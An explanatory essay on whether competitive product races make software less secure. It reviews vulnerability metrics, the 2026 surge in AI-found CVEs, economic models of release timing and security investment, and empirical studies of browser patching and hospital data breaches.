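# Do competitive product races make software less secure? The historical evidence

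## The claim and how software security is measured

In a product race, firms gain by releasing a product or feature before their rivals. Such races are common in software because early users attract more users and because a maker can repair a program after selling it. Many security experts think these races make software easier to attack. Testing and careful design take time, buyers cannot see whether a firm has done them, and a firm that does them may lose customers to a rival that releases first. In *Modelling the Security Ecosystem*, Frei, Schatzmann and colleagues describe this incentive as one in which users bear the costs of flaws while the maker keeps the profits.

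The claim has three links, and each needs its own test:

1. Rivalry brings release dates forward.
2. Earlier release leaves more vulnerabilities in the product.
3. Users suffer more harm.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Firms with rivals may compete on safety, or release on the date they would have picked anyway. An early product may have few flaws because it is small and simple. A product with many flaws may do little damage if its maker repairs them before attackers find them. So an experiment in which hurried programmers make more mistakes does not establish whether rivalry hurried programmers in real firms.

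Four markets supply most of the historical evidence.

| Market | Period | Main rivals | What they competed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsers | 1995–2001, and again from 2004 | Netscape Navigator and Microsoft Internet Explorer; later Firefox, Chrome and Safari | New features for web pages, later speed |
| Web application frameworks (ready-made code for building websites) | From 2004 | Ruby on Rails, Django, Laravel and others | How quickly a developer could get a site running |
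| Internet-connected devices | From about 2010 | Camera and router makers such as Hikvision, Dahua, TP-Link and D-Link, and many small brands | Price and easy setup |
| Mobile phones | From 2007 | Apple against Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi and other makers of Android phones | Hardware, price and frequent new models |

These cases are not equally good tests of the claim. Most frameworks are free, so their makers compete more for developers and reputation than for sales. Insecure devices often harm people other than their buyers, as in 2016, when the Mirai malware used hijacked cameras and routers to attack websites.

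### The basic measures

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to make the software do something its owner does not want. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a uniquely numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In 2025, more than 460 organizations, including software makers themselves, could issue these numbers, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025). Vulnerability density is the number of known vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code, which lets researchers compare programs of different sizes. Counts and densities are relevant to whether releasing software earlier leaves more vulnerabilities in it.

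Two measures of time are more closely related to harm. Patch time is the number of days between a maker learning of a vulnerability and releasing a fix. The exposure window is the time during which a user can be attacked through the vulnerability, ending when the fix is installed. Suppose a researcher finds a vulnerability on 1 March and tells the maker that day, the maker releases a fix on 15 April, and a user installs it on 30 June. The patch time is 45 days, and that user's exposure window, counted from discovery, is 121 days.

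Outsiders rarely know when a maker learned of a flaw, so researchers often measure patch time from the day the flaw became public. Frei and colleagues did this for more than 27,000 vulnerabilities disclosed between 1996 and 2008. In the example above, their method gives 14 days, while the true patch time is 45. It also makes secretive firms look faster than they are. If a maker keeps a report secret for a year, then publishes the flaw and the fix together, its measured patch time is zero.

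To tell whether rivalry brought a release date forward, researchers need release calendars, internal company records, or a measure of market concentration. Measures of flaws or fixes cannot establish this.

### Why a count of known vulnerabilities is a poor measure of quality

The number of CVEs recorded for a product depends partly on its quality, meaning how many flaws it contains, but also on search effort (the time, skill and tools that researchers and attackers use to look for flaws) and on the rules for reporting what they find.

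Over a program's life, searchers find some of its vulnerabilities, but nobody observes the total. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* uses a standard model from reliability engineering, which assumes that the rate of finding vulnerabilities is proportional to the number left. If a release starts with N vulnerabilities and searchers work through them at a rate b, which depends on search effort, they will have found N(1 − e^(−bt)) after t years.

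Two hypothetical browsers have a million lines of code each. Browser A is safer, with 200 vulnerabilities at release, but it is popular and many people search it for flaws (b = 0.6 a year). Browser B has 400 vulnerabilities, and few people search it (b = 0.1 a year).

| After one year | Browser A | Browser B |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities at release | 200 | 400 |
| Share found | 45% | 10% |
| Known vulnerabilities | 90 | 38 |
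| Known vulnerabilities per thousand lines | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| Still unfound | 110 | 362 |

Browser A has more than twice as many CVEs as Browser B but half as many flaws. Vulnerability density does not solve this problem, because dividing by lines of code corrects for size but not for search effort. Waiting helps, but slowly. B's total overtakes A's only in the seventh year, and only if both makers stop adding code until then, which no browser maker would do.

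If A's own staff found 60 of the 90 and A published those 60 under three shared numbers, A's total would drop to 33. That is below B's 38, so the ranking would now be correct, but only by accident.

Real vendor rankings have the same problem. In the lists that Frei and colleagues compiled, Microsoft had the most vulnerabilities of any vendor in every year from 2000 to 2007. Careless programming would produce that result, but so would a very large range of products or a large number of researchers looking for holes in Windows.

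Rescorla's results also make it hard to estimate how many flaws a release contains. If searching used up the supply of flaws, the discovery rate in a given release should fall over time, and researchers could estimate the total from the decline. But Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate over long periods, and a constant rate would give them no decline to extrapolate from.

### Firefox 150

In spring 2026, the effort spent searching for security bugs in Firefox jumped within weeks. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had used Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 security bugs that it fixed in Firefox 148. It then tried an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) announced on 21 April that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in that first trial. Firefox gets a new version about every four weeks, so the two releases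 are only about eight weeks of development apart.

The monthly figures show the same jump. Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes each month in 2025. Cyber Daily (2026) gives 61 for February 2026 and 76 for March. In April there were 423. Firefox was almost certainly getting safer that month, but using fixes per month as a measure of quality would make it look about fifteen times worse than in 2025.

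Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes one flaw that had been in the code for 15 years and another that had been there for 20. If haste caused the older one, that haste occurred around 2006, but a table of CVEs by year lists the flaw under 2026.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 vulnerabilities as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It assigns a high rating based on how the program crashes, usually without building a working attack, so the rating doesn't show that a flaw could cause harm on its own. An attacker normally has to chain several such flaws to get through the browser's layers of defence. The AI search logs recorded many attempts at one known type of escape, all of which failed because Mozilla had earlier redesigned that part of the browser. A count of vulnerabilities doesn't measure the benefit of such a redesign.

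The release also shows how much CVE counts depend on reporting rules. Mozilla's advisory (2026) lists 43 CVE entries for Firefox 150. Three of those entries together cover 316 bugs that Mozilla found itself. Some browser makers don't assign CVEs to flaws they find internally. The release would have about 38 entries under that rule, and roughly 350 if every bug got its own. Frei and colleagues counted only flaws with a CVE number, assuming that every relevant flaw would eventually get one, which is no longer true for Firefox.

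Mozilla concludes that the defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all. If so, defect counts will become a better measure of security as fewer defects remain unfound. This is a prediction from a company enthusiastic about its new tool, and Mozilla also says that its scans have not yet found every defect.

### CVE totals in 2026

CVE counts have since risen across the whole catalogue, as they did for Firefox. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. A public tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) reports that in June the incident-response association FIRST raised its forecast for the year to about 66,000, more than 46% above its original figure. By late September experts expected 96,000, and the catalogue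 passed that with six weeks of the year left.

AI probably explains much of the rise. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers told The Register that AI-assisted search drives "a majority of what we're seeing". The timing is consistent with this. According to NIST (2026), the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier, but the steepest rise came after April, when Mythos Preview and similar tools reached defenders. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos.

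But AI search explains only part of the growth in submissions. They had already increased by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, attributes part of the long-run growth to an increase in the number of organisations that may file entries. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that two large cataloguers, GitHub and VulnCheck itself, have widened their coverage and filled in old records. The amount of software has also grown.

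Even one AI developer's contribution is hard to measure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. That count understates the number of flaws, since the 271 Firefox flaws share three CVE numbers. Anthropic reports 37,966 findings, of which only 7,349 are public. But the 37,966 include some 1,654 duplicates, and the maintainers of the file-transfer tool curl judged that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities.

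Attacks have also increased, but by less than disclosures. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports counts from Google's threat analysts. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two thirds. VulnCheck, whose catalogue is much broader, lists 1,363 exploited vulnerabilities for 2026 up to mid-November and finds that the exploited share has held steady at about 1.4%. A count of exploited vulnerabilities is a closer measure of harm than a count of CVEs, but it also depends on which organization compiles it.

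Attackers have also become faster. According to VulnCheck, the median time from a CVE's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, so a patch delay that was harmless two years ago may now be harmful.

All this makes comparisons between 2026 and earlier years unreliable. A study that compared 2025 with 2026 could appear to show that almost any event in between caused a collapse in software security. Severity scores from before and after 15 April are also hard to compare, because NIST now analyses only the CVEs it considers most important and no longer routinely adds its own score where the submitter has supplied one.

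### The missing comparison

Even if someone knew every flaw in every product, the claim would be hard to test, because nobody can observe the same product built without rivals. Microsoft built Internet Explorer 4 to compete with Netscape, and we can't see how secure it would have been if the same programmers had built it in the same years without Netscape. Comparing Microsoft with a firm that had no competitors would not isolate the effect of competition, since the two would also differ in money, talent, type of product and number of users.

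A convincing substitute would start with a change in rivalry that had nothing to do with security, such as a competitor's sudden arrival or a merger that removed one. It would track a product affected by the change and a similar one that was not. Say both makers used to introduce 4 vulnerabilities per 100,000 new lines of code. After a rival enters one market, that maker's rate rises to 6, while the other maker's rises to 5. The race then accounts for an increase of 1, because the rate also rose by 1 in the market without a new rival. This estimate is valid only if both rates would have changed by the same amount had the rival not entered.

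The study would also need to date each flaw by when a programmer wrote it, which old source code often permits, and to search both products equally hard. An equal search used to be close to impossible, but it is now at least conceivable, because a researcher could run one AI model, with the same budget, over archived releases from before and after the rival's arrival. However, much of the relevant code is secret. A model trained on public records may also already know the published flaws in old versions, which would bias the search towards whatever people searched hardest the first time.

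Finally, the study would have to show that the release date moved, that the code written in the shortened period had more flaws than the code around it, and that attackers used those flaws against people who had not yet installed a fix. An experiment that assigns deadlines at random can settle the second point for its own participants, but it cannot reproduce a market and does not include real attacks.

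## What economic models predict

Economists can make the missing comparison in theory by modeling the same market with and without rivals. Such a model shows which decisions would be profitable under certain assumptions about users, costs and rivals, but it isn't evidence of what firms did. The models below reach different conclusions about whether competition harms security, mostly because they make different assumptions about whether users can observe security and how firms earn money.

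### Why an early lead can be worth the flaws

The standard economic case for the claim comes from Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge. His paper *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) starts with network effects, which make a program more valuable to each user as more people use it. When developers began to expect the PC to outsell the Mac, they wrote for the PC first and for the Mac later, if at all. The PC then had more software, so more people bought one, which gave developers still more reason to write for it.

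The first copy of a program may cost millions to produce and later copies almost nothing, so firms with interchangeable programs can keep undercutting one another until the price is close to zero. To recover its costs, a firm needs customers who will not leave for a cheaper rival, and switching costs help keep them. A customer who has converted files, retrained staff and bought add-on programs will put up with a lot before switching.

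*Economics*, a chapter of Anderson's later textbook, uses an example to show what customer lock-in is worth. A company has 100 staff using Microsoft Office at $150 a copy and could switch to a free program. If switching would cost less than $15,000, the company switches. If it would cost more, Microsoft can raise its price. By this reasoning, a software firm is worth the total cost to its customers of switching away.

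Markets with network effects tend to end up with one dominant firm, so a company that delays its release risks losing the market. Suppose 1,000 companies are about to choose between two new programs, and their combined business is worth $15 million to the winner. If one maker spent three more months on security, it would save $1 million in later repairs but cut its chance of winning from 50% to 40%, an expected loss of $1.5 million. Because the expected loss exceeds the saving, it releases now. Anderson describes this policy as "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He considers it perfectly rational in many markets with network effects, though cynics blamed it on Bill Gates's character.

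The result depends heavily on how much a delay reduces the firm's chance of winning the market. If waiting three months lowered that chance by only five percentage points, the expected loss would be $750,000 and the firm would do better to wait. Anderson doesn't estimate the reduction, and the first firm in a market has often failed to win it. Netscape was ahead of Internet Explorer but lost, and Facebook was one of 40 to 50 social-network startups before it pulled ahead. A firm needs to be the first to reach a critical mass of users, so a firm that is behind also has a reason to hurry.

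Anderson also attributes some weak security to a cause other than haste. Windows 95 and 98 had little security support, and application developers could easily bypass the access controls in Windows NT. Strict controls would have made those developers' work harder, and a new platform needs developers even more than it needs users. Microsoft could have made the same choice even with another year, so poor security in a winning product does not show that its maker rushed. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore argue that once a vendor dominates its market, it may add more security than users need, in forms that make it harder for customers to leave.

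### Buyers who cannot see security

Anderson also argues, drawing on the economist George Akerlof, that customers won't pay extra for a safer product, which removes one reason a firm might have to resist the rush.

Suppose a used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers can tell them apart. Buyers will offer $2,000, the average value. No owner of a good car will accept that, so only lemons are put up for sale. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. The good cars stay unsold, although many people would pay $3,000 for one if they could recognise it.

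Suppose that thorough testing adds $5 to the cost of each copy of a program, and that users would gladly pay $20 for the extra safety if they could check it. They can't, so they pay the careful firm and the careless firm the same price, and the careful firm earns $5 less per copy. Anderson and Moore think software can be even worse than a lemons market, because often the vendor does not know how secure its own product is. The usual remedy is an outside evaluation. Anderson objects that under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, the maker picks and pays the evaluator, and so has a reason to choose whoever asks the fewest questions.

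This argument applies even without a race, since a firm with no rivals and unlimited time would also neglect security if its customers could not tell how secure its products were. Insecure products in a competitive market could therefore be explained by either of Anderson's arguments, which call for different remedies. If buyers' ignorance is the cause, slowing the race would do little, but a security rating that buyers trusted might help a great deal.

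### Releasing early and patching later

Unlike Anderson's verbal argument, *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) uses a formal model of a firm that chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards.

The central assumption is that a patch costs the same to make however many copies the firm has sold. If a fix costs $500,000 to write and test, that is $50 per user with 10,000 users and 5 cents per user with 10 million. A car maker, by contrast, pays $1 billion to replace a $100 part in 10 million cars. The software firm could fix the program before release for about the same $500,000, but it would have nothing to sell in the meantime. A firm with a large market therefore has more reason to release early, with more bugs, and patch later. Early release and investment in patching reinforce each other, since a firm that invests more in its ability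 to patch can enter the market sooner.

In the model from the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. A likely reason is that the monopolist counts only its own revenue and ignores the share of the benefit from an earlier release that goes to users. Compared with a monopolist selling a physical product at similar costs, though, the software firm releases with more bugs and spends more on support afterwards.

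Arora and colleagues then add a rival to their model. The firm whose product users value more always releases it earlier than a monopolist would, and with more bugs at first. Its customers still get more value than a monopolist's would, because they can use the product sooner and because the firm invests more in patching.

A small example shows when that can happen. A program is worth $10 a month to a user, and its flaws cause an expected $3 of harm for each month that the user goes without the fix. The maker can release it now with the flaws, or in six months without them. Over the next two years:

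| | Months of use | Months exposed | Value minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released now, user installs fix after 6 months | 24 | 6 | $222 |
| Released now, user installs fix after 18 months | 24 | 18 | $186 |
| Released now, user never installs fix | 24 | 24 | $168 |
| Released in 6 months without the flaws | 18 | 0 | $180 |

The early release is better for users who install the fix reasonably soon and worse for those who never do. This is a weakness in the optimistic reading, because many people do not install updates and some cheap devices never receive any.

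The example also leaves out harm to other people. If each month of exposure costs them another $8, as it might when criminals use a hijacked camera to attack websites, the early release with a six-month fix is worth $174 to society. Waiting is then better for society, although the camera's owner still prefers to have it early.

Security flaws also differ from ordinary bugs in how a fix affects users who have not installed it. A bug that crashes a word processor does them about the same damage before and after the maker announces a fix. With a security flaw, attackers can study the patch to find the hole, so a patch that protects the users who install it may put the others in more danger. The $3 a month would then rise when the maker released the patch.

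### Browsers that compete on security

In the models so far, rivals compete for an early lead and security suffers. They could also compete on security itself. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, models browser makers that give their product away and earn money from each user's web traffic, mainly through search advertising. The symbols are:

- n, the number of firms
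- s_i, the level of security that firm i chooses, and S, the sum of all firms' levels
- a, the revenue from each user
- φ, the cost parameter: a security level of s_i costs the firm φs_i²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last
- b_i, the share of all users who are loyal to firm i and stay whatever happens, and B, the sum of these shares over all firms

Every user has exactly one browser. The users who are not loyal to anyone, a share of 1 − B, divide themselves among the firms in proportion to security. A browser that provides 30% of the total security S gets 30% of them. Firm i's profit is therefore

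π_i = a[b_i + (1 − B)s_i/S] − φs_i²/2

The firm raises s_i until the revenue from a little more security equals its cost:

a(1 − B)(S − s_i)/S² = φs_i

The firms differ only in their loyal users, and b_i has dropped out of this condition, so they all choose the same level s. Then S = ns, and the condition becomes a(1 − B)(n − 1)/(n²s) = φs. Solving for s gives

s* = √((1 − B)(n − 1)a/(n²φ))

With a/φ = 1, the formula gives these levels of security per firm:

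| Number of firms | No loyal users (B = 0) | Half loyal (B = 0.5) | Three quarters loyal (B = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

In Jo's model, a monopolist invests nothing in security, because security costs money and everyone uses its browser anyway. Firms invest most when there are two of them, and less with each additional rival. With two equal firms, a maker that improves its security by 1% gains about 0.25% of the users who are free to move. With five firms it gains only 0.16%, because it starts from a smaller share. Jo's summary is that security decreases as competitors are added, but this holds only from two firms upwards. The largest change in the table is the increase in investment from one firm to two.

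Total spending on security rises with the number of firms, even though each browser becomes less secure. If a and φ both equal 1, two firms without loyal users spend 0.25 between them, and five spend 0.40. This happens because each firm pays separately for the same kind of work.

Loyal users weaken every firm's incentive to invest in security. When 36% of users are loyal, two competing firms invest 0.40 each, the same as five firms with no loyal users. Jo concludes that a highly dominant firm invests less as its market share grows, because the added share brings more loyal users. This conflicts with Anderson and Moore's prediction that the winner adds security. Jo's formula includes the total number of loyal users, B, but not the firm's own, b_i, so a newcomer with no loyal users invests as little as the dominant firm it is challenging. In practice, one would expect the newcomer to invest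 more.

Jo notes that users may be loyal because they are poorly informed about security. If all users are loyal for this reason, B = 1 and no firm invests in security, as in the lemons result. The model's favourable result for a duopoly thus depends on users who notice security and switch browsers over it. The model also treats security as the only quality that matters, though Jo acknowledges that people also choose browsers for speed and ease of use. It has no release date, so it cannot show what happens when a firm must choose between releasing a safer browser and releasing one sooner. Jo tested the model's predictions on browser makers' patch times, most recently in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (2024).

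### When users pay a price

The browsers in Jo's model are free. *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (De Cornière and Taylor, 2024) shows that when firms charge a price, a second firm can have the opposite effect on security. The model adds hackers, who prefer products with many users because a successful attack there pays more. Only some buyers can see how secure each product is.

When the two firms charge for their products, both prefer to invest less in security because strong security sets off a price war. While security is weak, a price cut brings in customers but also makes the product a bigger target for attackers, which costs the firm money and puts off informed buyers. Both firms therefore hold back from cutting prices until better security removes this deterrent.

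Let h be a hacker's gain per customer, Δ the damage to a firm from a successful attack, L the loss to each of its customers, k the cost parameter for security and μ the share of informed buyers. The best share of vulnerabilities for a firm to fix, from society's point of view, is h(L + 2Δ)/(2k + h(L + 2Δ)). The two competing firms choose to fix h(4Δ − Lμ)/(6k + h(4Δ − Lμ)). If h, Δ, L and k all equal 1, the best share for society is 60%, but the firms fix 40% if no buyers are informed and 33% if all are.

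In this case, informed buyers make security worse, the opposite of what the lemons argument implies. But if better security also attracts people who would otherwise have bought nothing, more informed buyers can raise investment, although the firms still invest too little.

If users value a product highly enough, a monopolist that charges for it chooses the efficient level of security, because it can raise its price by whatever a safer product saves them. Adding a second firm then lowers investment in security, but further firms can raise it again because each has less influence on its rivals' prices. In Jo's model, by contrast, the second firm raises investment and later firms lower it.

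When firms earn money from advertising instead of prices, de Cornière and Taylor agree with Jo that two firms invest more in security than one. They may even invest more than is worthwhile, as each tries to take informed users from the other. The source of revenue therefore matters for the historical cases. Browser makers in the 1990s sold their product or bundled it with other software, whereas today's browsers earn money from search advertising. Phones and cameras are sold for a price. These models imply that a monopolist's first rival would improve security in a market for free browsers and could worsen it in a market for cameras. But both markets already have several firms. Adding another lowers each browser's security in Jo's model, while it can raise security in de Cornière and Taylor's model of a market with prices.

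### Software that the vendor runs

If firms release flawed products because users bear the cost, firms that bear more of the cost themselves should release later and with fewer flaws. Software as a service provides a test of this reasoning. The vendor runs the program on its own computers and customers use it over the internet, so the vendor bears more of the cost of a flaw than it would if customers ran the program themselves.

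*Patching the Cloud* (2015) models a single vendor under both arrangements and finds the opposite. When the vendor runs the software itself, it releases it earlier, with more defects, and later patches a smaller share of them. It also makes a larger profit despite higher costs, which may partly explain the earlier release, since each month of delay loses more profit.

Even with more defects, the vendor's software may still have fewer after patching than would be efficient for society, much as the monopolist in *Sell First, Fix Later* is too cautious. But the model undermines the simple idea that a firm will slow down once it has to pay for its mistakes, an idea that also underlies many proposals for legal liability. And because the vendor has no competitors, a product race cannot explain its early, flawed release.

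### The predictions side by side

The models that cover patching predict how much a firm spends on it or what share of flaws it fixes, but none predicts patch time in days.

| Model | Release date | Flaws at release | Patching | Assumption that drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson, race for the market | Earlier | More | Left until later versions | An early lead wins customers who cannot easily leave |
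| Anderson, lemons | No prediction | More, with or without rivals | Neglected if buyers cannot see it | Buyers cannot tell safe products from unsafe ones |
| Arora and colleagues, monopolist | Later than is best for society | Fewer than is best for society | More spending than for a physical product | A patch costs the same for any number of copies |
| Arora and colleagues, two firms | Earlier than a monopolist, for the firm with the more valued product | More | More spending by that firm | Users gain from early use and from later patches |
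| Jo, free browsers | No prediction | Most with one firm, fewest with two | Fastest with two firms, if patching speed reflects security investment | Users who are not loyal choose by security |
| De Cornière and Taylor, products with a price | No prediction | More than is efficient; two firms can do worse than one | No separate prediction | Better security leads to lower prices |
| De Cornière and Taylor, products funded by advertising | No prediction | Fewer with two firms than with one | No separate prediction | Security attracts informed users from the rival |
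| *Patching the Cloud* | Earlier than for software that customers run | More | Smaller share of defects fixed | The vendor runs the software and bears more of the cost of defects |

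## Statistical studies of competition and security

Few researchers have tested in real markets whether competition is associated with better or worse security, and those who did got conflicting answers. None observed a firm releasing a product earlier because of a rival, or counted a product's flaws at release. They measured what happened later, such as how long makers took to fix known flaws and how often patient records leaked. Their results therefore provide evidence on the third link of the claim, harm to users, but almost none on the first two.

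### Vendors that share a flaw

Companies often ship the same flawed code, for instance because they built their products on the same free library. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) used this overlap to study whether a vendor fixes a flaw faster when other companies have it too. It compared flaws that affect one vendor with flaws that affect many, using data on many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003.

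Arora and colleagues found evidence of two effects that give a software maker reason to hurry its fix once another maker has fixed the same flaw. The first is competition. If two mail servers share a flaw and one is fixed first, customers can see that the other maker is slower and may hold it against that maker. The second is that attackers can study the released patch, find the flaw and use it against products that are still unpatched. This can happen even when the products don't compete, such as when a router maker is the first to fix a flaw that mail servers share.

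*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), an earlier workshop version of the study, estimated how much two competitive pressures sped up patches. Competition from vendors of similar products brought a patch forward by 52 days on average. The threat that another affected vendor would release a patch first, and so reveal the flaw, brought it forward by about 24 days. These figures are best treated as rough estimates because the researchers revised the work before publishing it.

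The workshop version also found that firms with 10% higher sales released patches about 2.5 days earlier. *Sell First, Fix Later* would predict this, since a patch costs the same to make no matter how many copies it repairs.

However, the number of vendors that share a flaw is not random. A flaw that many vendors share is probably in a well-known component, gets more publicity and attracts more people who can help fix it. One vendor may also be able to copy another's patch. Each of these factors could shorten patch time without any rivalry, and their effects are hard to separate from the effect of fear of losing customers.

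Even a fast patch may arrive too late for many users. *The Attack of the Clones* (2015) examined ten common applications, using data from computers whose owners shared their download records with the security firm Symantec. When two applications contained the same flawed code, their patches came a median of 11 days apart, and up to 118 days apart. During that gap, attackers could use the published patch for one application to attack the other. By the time working attacks appeared, the median share of vulnerable computers with the fix was at most 14%. Users remain exposed until they install a patch, and for most users in this data, the vendor's speed in releasing it did not determine whether they were safe.

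### Fewer rivals and faster browser patches

For browsers, Jo found the opposite: makers released patches sooner when they had fewer competitors.

The 2017 version of the study covers 586 cases from 2007 to 2016 in which the Zero Day Initiative, iDefense or Google's Project Zero reported a flaw to a browser maker. The first two programmes paid outside researchers for flaws. All three publish the date on which they told the maker, so Jo could measure patch time from that date instead of from public disclosure. The average was 100 days and the longest was 302.

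Jo measured competition in two ways. The first was the number of browser makers with more than 0.5% of the market in the quarter when the report arrived. This number varied between four and eight. The second was the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. A higher HHI means a more concentrated market. With shares written as fractions, five equal firms give 5 × 0.2² = 0.20 and four give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25.

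The regression compares patch times while holding constant the flaw's type and severity, the software's age, its maker and the general trend over time. Having one fewer competitor was associated with a patch about 5.5 days sooner. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 10.2 days, so the effect could be very small. At the estimated rate, going from eight makers to four would bring patches about 22 days sooner. An increase of 0.1 in the HHI, a measure of market concentration, was associated with patches about 8.5 days sooner. In the version published in 2024, which uses data from 2009 to 2018, Jo again finds that concentration can speed up patches.

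Other differences were larger. Mozilla patched Firefox about 24 days faster than Microsoft patched Internet Explorer. Patch times also fell by about 1.5 days a quarter, or 60 days over the decade, regardless of the number of competitors.

That trend makes the competition result fragile. Every browser faces the same number of competitors in a given quarter, so the 586 cases contain at most 40 separate observations of the market, and the number of competitors took only five values. If Microsoft hired more security staff in a year when a small browser happened to drop below 0.5%, the effect of the hiring could appear in the regression as an effect of competition. Jo removes a straight-line trend, but that doesn't account for a sudden improvement. The margins of error also treat the cases as independent, so the true range is probably wider than 0.7 to 10.2 days.

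Internet Explorer also dominates the sample, with 441 of the 586 cases (75%). Chrome accounts for 32 (about 5%), although it had 30% of the browser flaws listed in the National Vulnerability Database over the same years. The study therefore mostly measures how quickly Microsoft responded to flaws while its browser was losing users. It also includes only flaws that the maker eventually fixed, so flaws that a maker ignored do not count against that maker.

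Jo also finds that the benefit of having fewer competitors shrinks for a dominant browser, defined as one with at least 40% or at least 50% of the market. The evidence for this is weaker, because the effect is statistically significant only in negative binomial regressions, a method designed for counts, and not in the ordinary regressions beside them. The negative binomial regressions also imply that makers fixed severe flaws more slowly than minor ones and that patches became slower over the decade, while Jo's other regressions show the reverse on both points. Only about 53 cases involve a browser with at least half the market, and many of them probably date from Internet Explorer's last years as the dominant browser, when much else about Microsoft's security work was different.

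The results fit the part of Jo's theoretical model in which security declines with each firm after the second. But the market had between four and eight browser makers throughout, so the data cannot test the largest change the model predicts, from one firm to two.

Patch time also doesn't measure how many flaws a browser had at release. Internet News' *Firefox has the most bugs and the fastest fixes* (2009) reports that the security firm Secunia counted 115 reported flaws in Firefox for 2008, compared with 32 in Safari, 31 in Internet Explorer and 30 in Opera. Yet Firefox also had the fastest fixes. Both the flaw count and the patch time could be misleading about the code itself, since Firefox's source is public and easier to search for flaws.

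### Hospitals that compete for patients

Data breaches are a more direct measure of harm than patch times. Gaynor, Hydari and Telang (2012), in *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?*, compared about 200 data breaches at US hospitals between January 2006 and August 2011. Hospitals suit such a study because patients mostly choose among those nearby, which gives each market a clear boundary. The researchers divided the country into 381 urban areas and calculated each area's HHI from its hospitals' shares of beds. Shares here are percentages, so an area with only one hospital has an HHI of 100² = 10,000.

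Their main model has the form

expected breaches = exp(β₀ + β₁·HHI + β₂·beds + β₃·population + …)

with further controls for income and for how long the state had required hospitals to disclose breaches. The estimate of β₁ is −0.0519 for each 100 points of HHI. Since e^(−0.0519) = 0.949, an area with an HHI 100 points higher had about 5% fewer breaches. Five equal hospitals give an HHI of 2,000 and four give 2,500. That difference of 500 points implies 23% fewer breaches, which Gaynor and colleagues round to about 25%.

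Part of the drop may occur simply because there are fewer hospitals to breach. If every hospital had the same risk, an area with four hospitals would have 20% fewer breaches than an area with five. The model controls for the total number of beds but not for the number of hospitals. With the same number of beds, though, the four hospitals would each be larger, and larger hospitals in this data had more breaches, so having fewer hospitals probably explains only some of the drop.

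A better test is whether an individual hospital was safer in a concentrated area. Gaynor and colleagues ran six versions of this test on up to 4,040 hospitals. All six estimates are in the same direction as the main result, but only the simplest is statistically significant. When the researchers controlled for the number of security staff, missing records cut the sample to 562 hospitals. The test also compares different places rather than the same places over time. A town with one hospital differs from a large city in many ways that these controls don't capture, including how likely the press is to report a breach.

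To explain the result, Gaynor and colleagues suggest that hospitals with rivals move money from things patients cannot see to things they can. Patients can compare rooms, waiting times and reputations, but they cannot judge how well a hospital protects its records. A hospital with no rivals gains less from a new wing, so it loses less business if it spends the money on security instead. This explanation is supported by the finding that hospitals in competitive areas were more likely to train new doctors, to have links with a medical school and to belong to the national council of teaching hospitals, all of which are expensive and visible signs of quality. But a teaching hospital also has many trainees handling records, which could cause more breaches even if it spent as much on security as other hospitals.

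The explanation is close to Anderson's lemons argument, with competition making the neglect worse. A software maker could respond to rivals in the same way, by moving programmers from testing to features. But the hospitals in this study use software rather than sell it, so they have no release date to bring forward, and many hospital breaches involve lost papers or staff errors. The result supports the idea that competition can reduce spending on security that customers can't see, but it is not evidence that product races do so.

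### The monoculture argument

An older argument is that too little competition makes software less secure. *CyberInsecurity* (2003), by Dan Geer and six other security experts, including Bruce Schneier, warned against an "IT monoculture", in which most people depend on one system. According to Jo's summary, the paper gave two reasons. Users of the same system share its vulnerabilities, so one attack works on all of them. A dominant vendor also has less incentive to provide good security, because its customers have few alternatives.

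These reasons don't always apply together. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread through computers running Windows, which then had 87% of the desktop market. The number of identical targets made the attack far more damaging. But Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months earlier, so the outbreak is poor evidence that a dominant vendor is slow to fix flaws.

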